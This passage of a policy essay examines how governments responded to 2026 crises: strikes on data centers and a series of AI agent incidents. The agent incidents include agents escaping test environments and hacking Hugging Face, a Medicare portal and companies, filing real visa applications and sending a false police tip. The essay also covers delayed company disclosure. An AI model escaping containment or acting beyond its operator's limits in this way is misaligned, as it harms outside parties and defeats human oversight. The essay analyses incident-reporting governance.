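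The two sides also disagreed about what the data centers were for. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making the sites serve the US military as well as civilians. The law of war already covered the sites, but no authority that both sides accepted could decide whether Iran had broken it. No new international rule on data centers appears to have followed. Owners and host governments turned to stronger buildings and more scattered sites.

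Russia and Ukraine came closer to suffering equally, since each damaged several of the other's data centers. Yet neither government has publicly proposed a mutual ban, and the exchange of attacks continued after the first strikes on Yandex. The damage might have given both a reason to stop, but they were already fighting a war in which each hoped to gain by hurting the other's economy.

### AI agents outside their tests

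A third series of shocks came from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the company's closed test environments and hacked Hugging Face. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta 2026) describes other cases. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked. An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the break-in, by writing to a general public inbox.

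Agents also reached US government websites, though most of the known cases were less serious than a break-in. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that OpenAI's agents read public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and used public Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no sign that they had entered accounts or changed anything. Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site using a simple method. It also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice Department and several state governments, but couldn't trace all of it to OpenAI.

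Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but went looking for the real one when the practice form failed to load. In another test, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which Anthropic didn't notice until late September.

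These incidents meet the four conditions better than the strikes do. The damage was small and mostly fell on American organizations, but any country with computers on the internet could be hit next. Governments also had more reliable facts, because OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigate it. Still, outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that OpenAI left the Australian case off a list of incidents it published after notifying the government.

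| Condition | Gulf strikes | Russian–Ukrainian exchange | AI agent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm shared evenly | No | Between the two countries only | Small damage so far, but a common risk |
| Existing institutions | Law of war, with no enforcer both sides accept | Law of war, with a court that can judge mainly one side | National and EU agencies, none shared by the US and China |
| Agreed facts | On the damage, not on military use | On the damage, not on military use | On the main incidents, though companies control much of the evidence |
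| Concentrated authority | None over both sides | None over both sides | Partly in Washington, none internationally |
| New rules | None apparent | None apparent | Voluntary American practices; US–China channel with disputed causes |

### What followed the agent incidents

Washington responded mainly with requests. The White House accord of September 29, reached four days after OpenAI's disclosure about government websites, is voluntary. In October the administration's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it asked Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to design a reporting process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and investigating incidents.

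Hoefer explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that breach the limits its operator set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. Companies should keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, investigate the cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. They can also report near-misses, which could reveal a common weakness before it causes serious harm.

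An incident report that explains exactly what a company's engineers knew could help another developer prevent an accident, but it could also help someone sue the company. Rival governments face a similar problem, because a full account of an incident might show the other side how an advanced model works or how to attack it.

Several members of Congress want binding rules. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. Two representatives have proposed security standards for agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions,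 lawmakers say*). But Hawley, a Republican, is at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found that no federal law clearly required companies to report such incidents.

The companies are also writing rules for themselves. Görgen writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create a standards body that would decide how developers report incidents.

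### What the dates can show

The binding rules that now apply to these incidents predate them. California's reporting law, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York passed a similar law the same year, which sets a 72-hour deadline and takes effect in January 2027. Both laws define a critical incident so narrowly that, according to Fischer and Presta, none of the known cases clearly qualifies.

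The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires reports of serious incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack under the Act. EU officials found the report inadequate and began to investigate. On December 4, Reuters relayed a report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month. The attack may lead to the first real enforcement of a law that predates it, which fits the Chatham House finding that crises mostly activate existing institutions.

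| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | US and China agree to hold an AI dialogue | Not binding |
| June 25 | House bill on reporting dangerous capabilities | Not law |
| July | OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | |
| July 23 | House "kill switch" bill | Not law |
| September 26 | US and China announce the incident channel | Not binding |
| September 29 | White House accord | Voluntary |
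| October | Federal practices for AI incidents | Voluntary |

PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) shows that at least one reporting bill came before the Hugging Face attack, so Congress was already considering reporting requirements. The attack also can't have caused Washington and Beijing to agree to a dialogue, because they had agreed two months earlier. Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026) reports that Chinese state media confirmed the agreement at the time.

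The incident channel is a harder case because it came after the attack and deals with the same kind of danger. But Chinese experts had suggested something similar in the spring. On May 12, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and recommended ways to communicate about incidents (aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). The same newsletter describes a Chinese think tank's essay that cited Mythos, Anthropic's powerful new model, as an example of rapidly advancing capabilities. Better models may therefore have worried both governments before any agent caused a public crisis.

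Other alarming events happened at about the same time. *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) lists headlines from early September about AI researchers warning of human extinction and Iran using an American model to target warships. Any of these could have influenced officials, as could the approaching summit, where both governments wanted results to announce.

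Timing alone can't separate these causes. Better evidence would be internal records showing that officials changed their position because of an incident, or a rule whose content clearly addresses one. The federal practices provide the second kind of evidence, since they describe almost exactly what the agents did. The sponsors of the "kill switch" bill openly tied it to the Hugging Face attack. There is no such evidence so far for the US–China channel, and the published terms are too vague to show which events the negotiators had in mind.

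Even if a crisis clearly moved both leaders to act, their officials would still have to do much of the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both countries need agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up on decisions. Without them, the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process".
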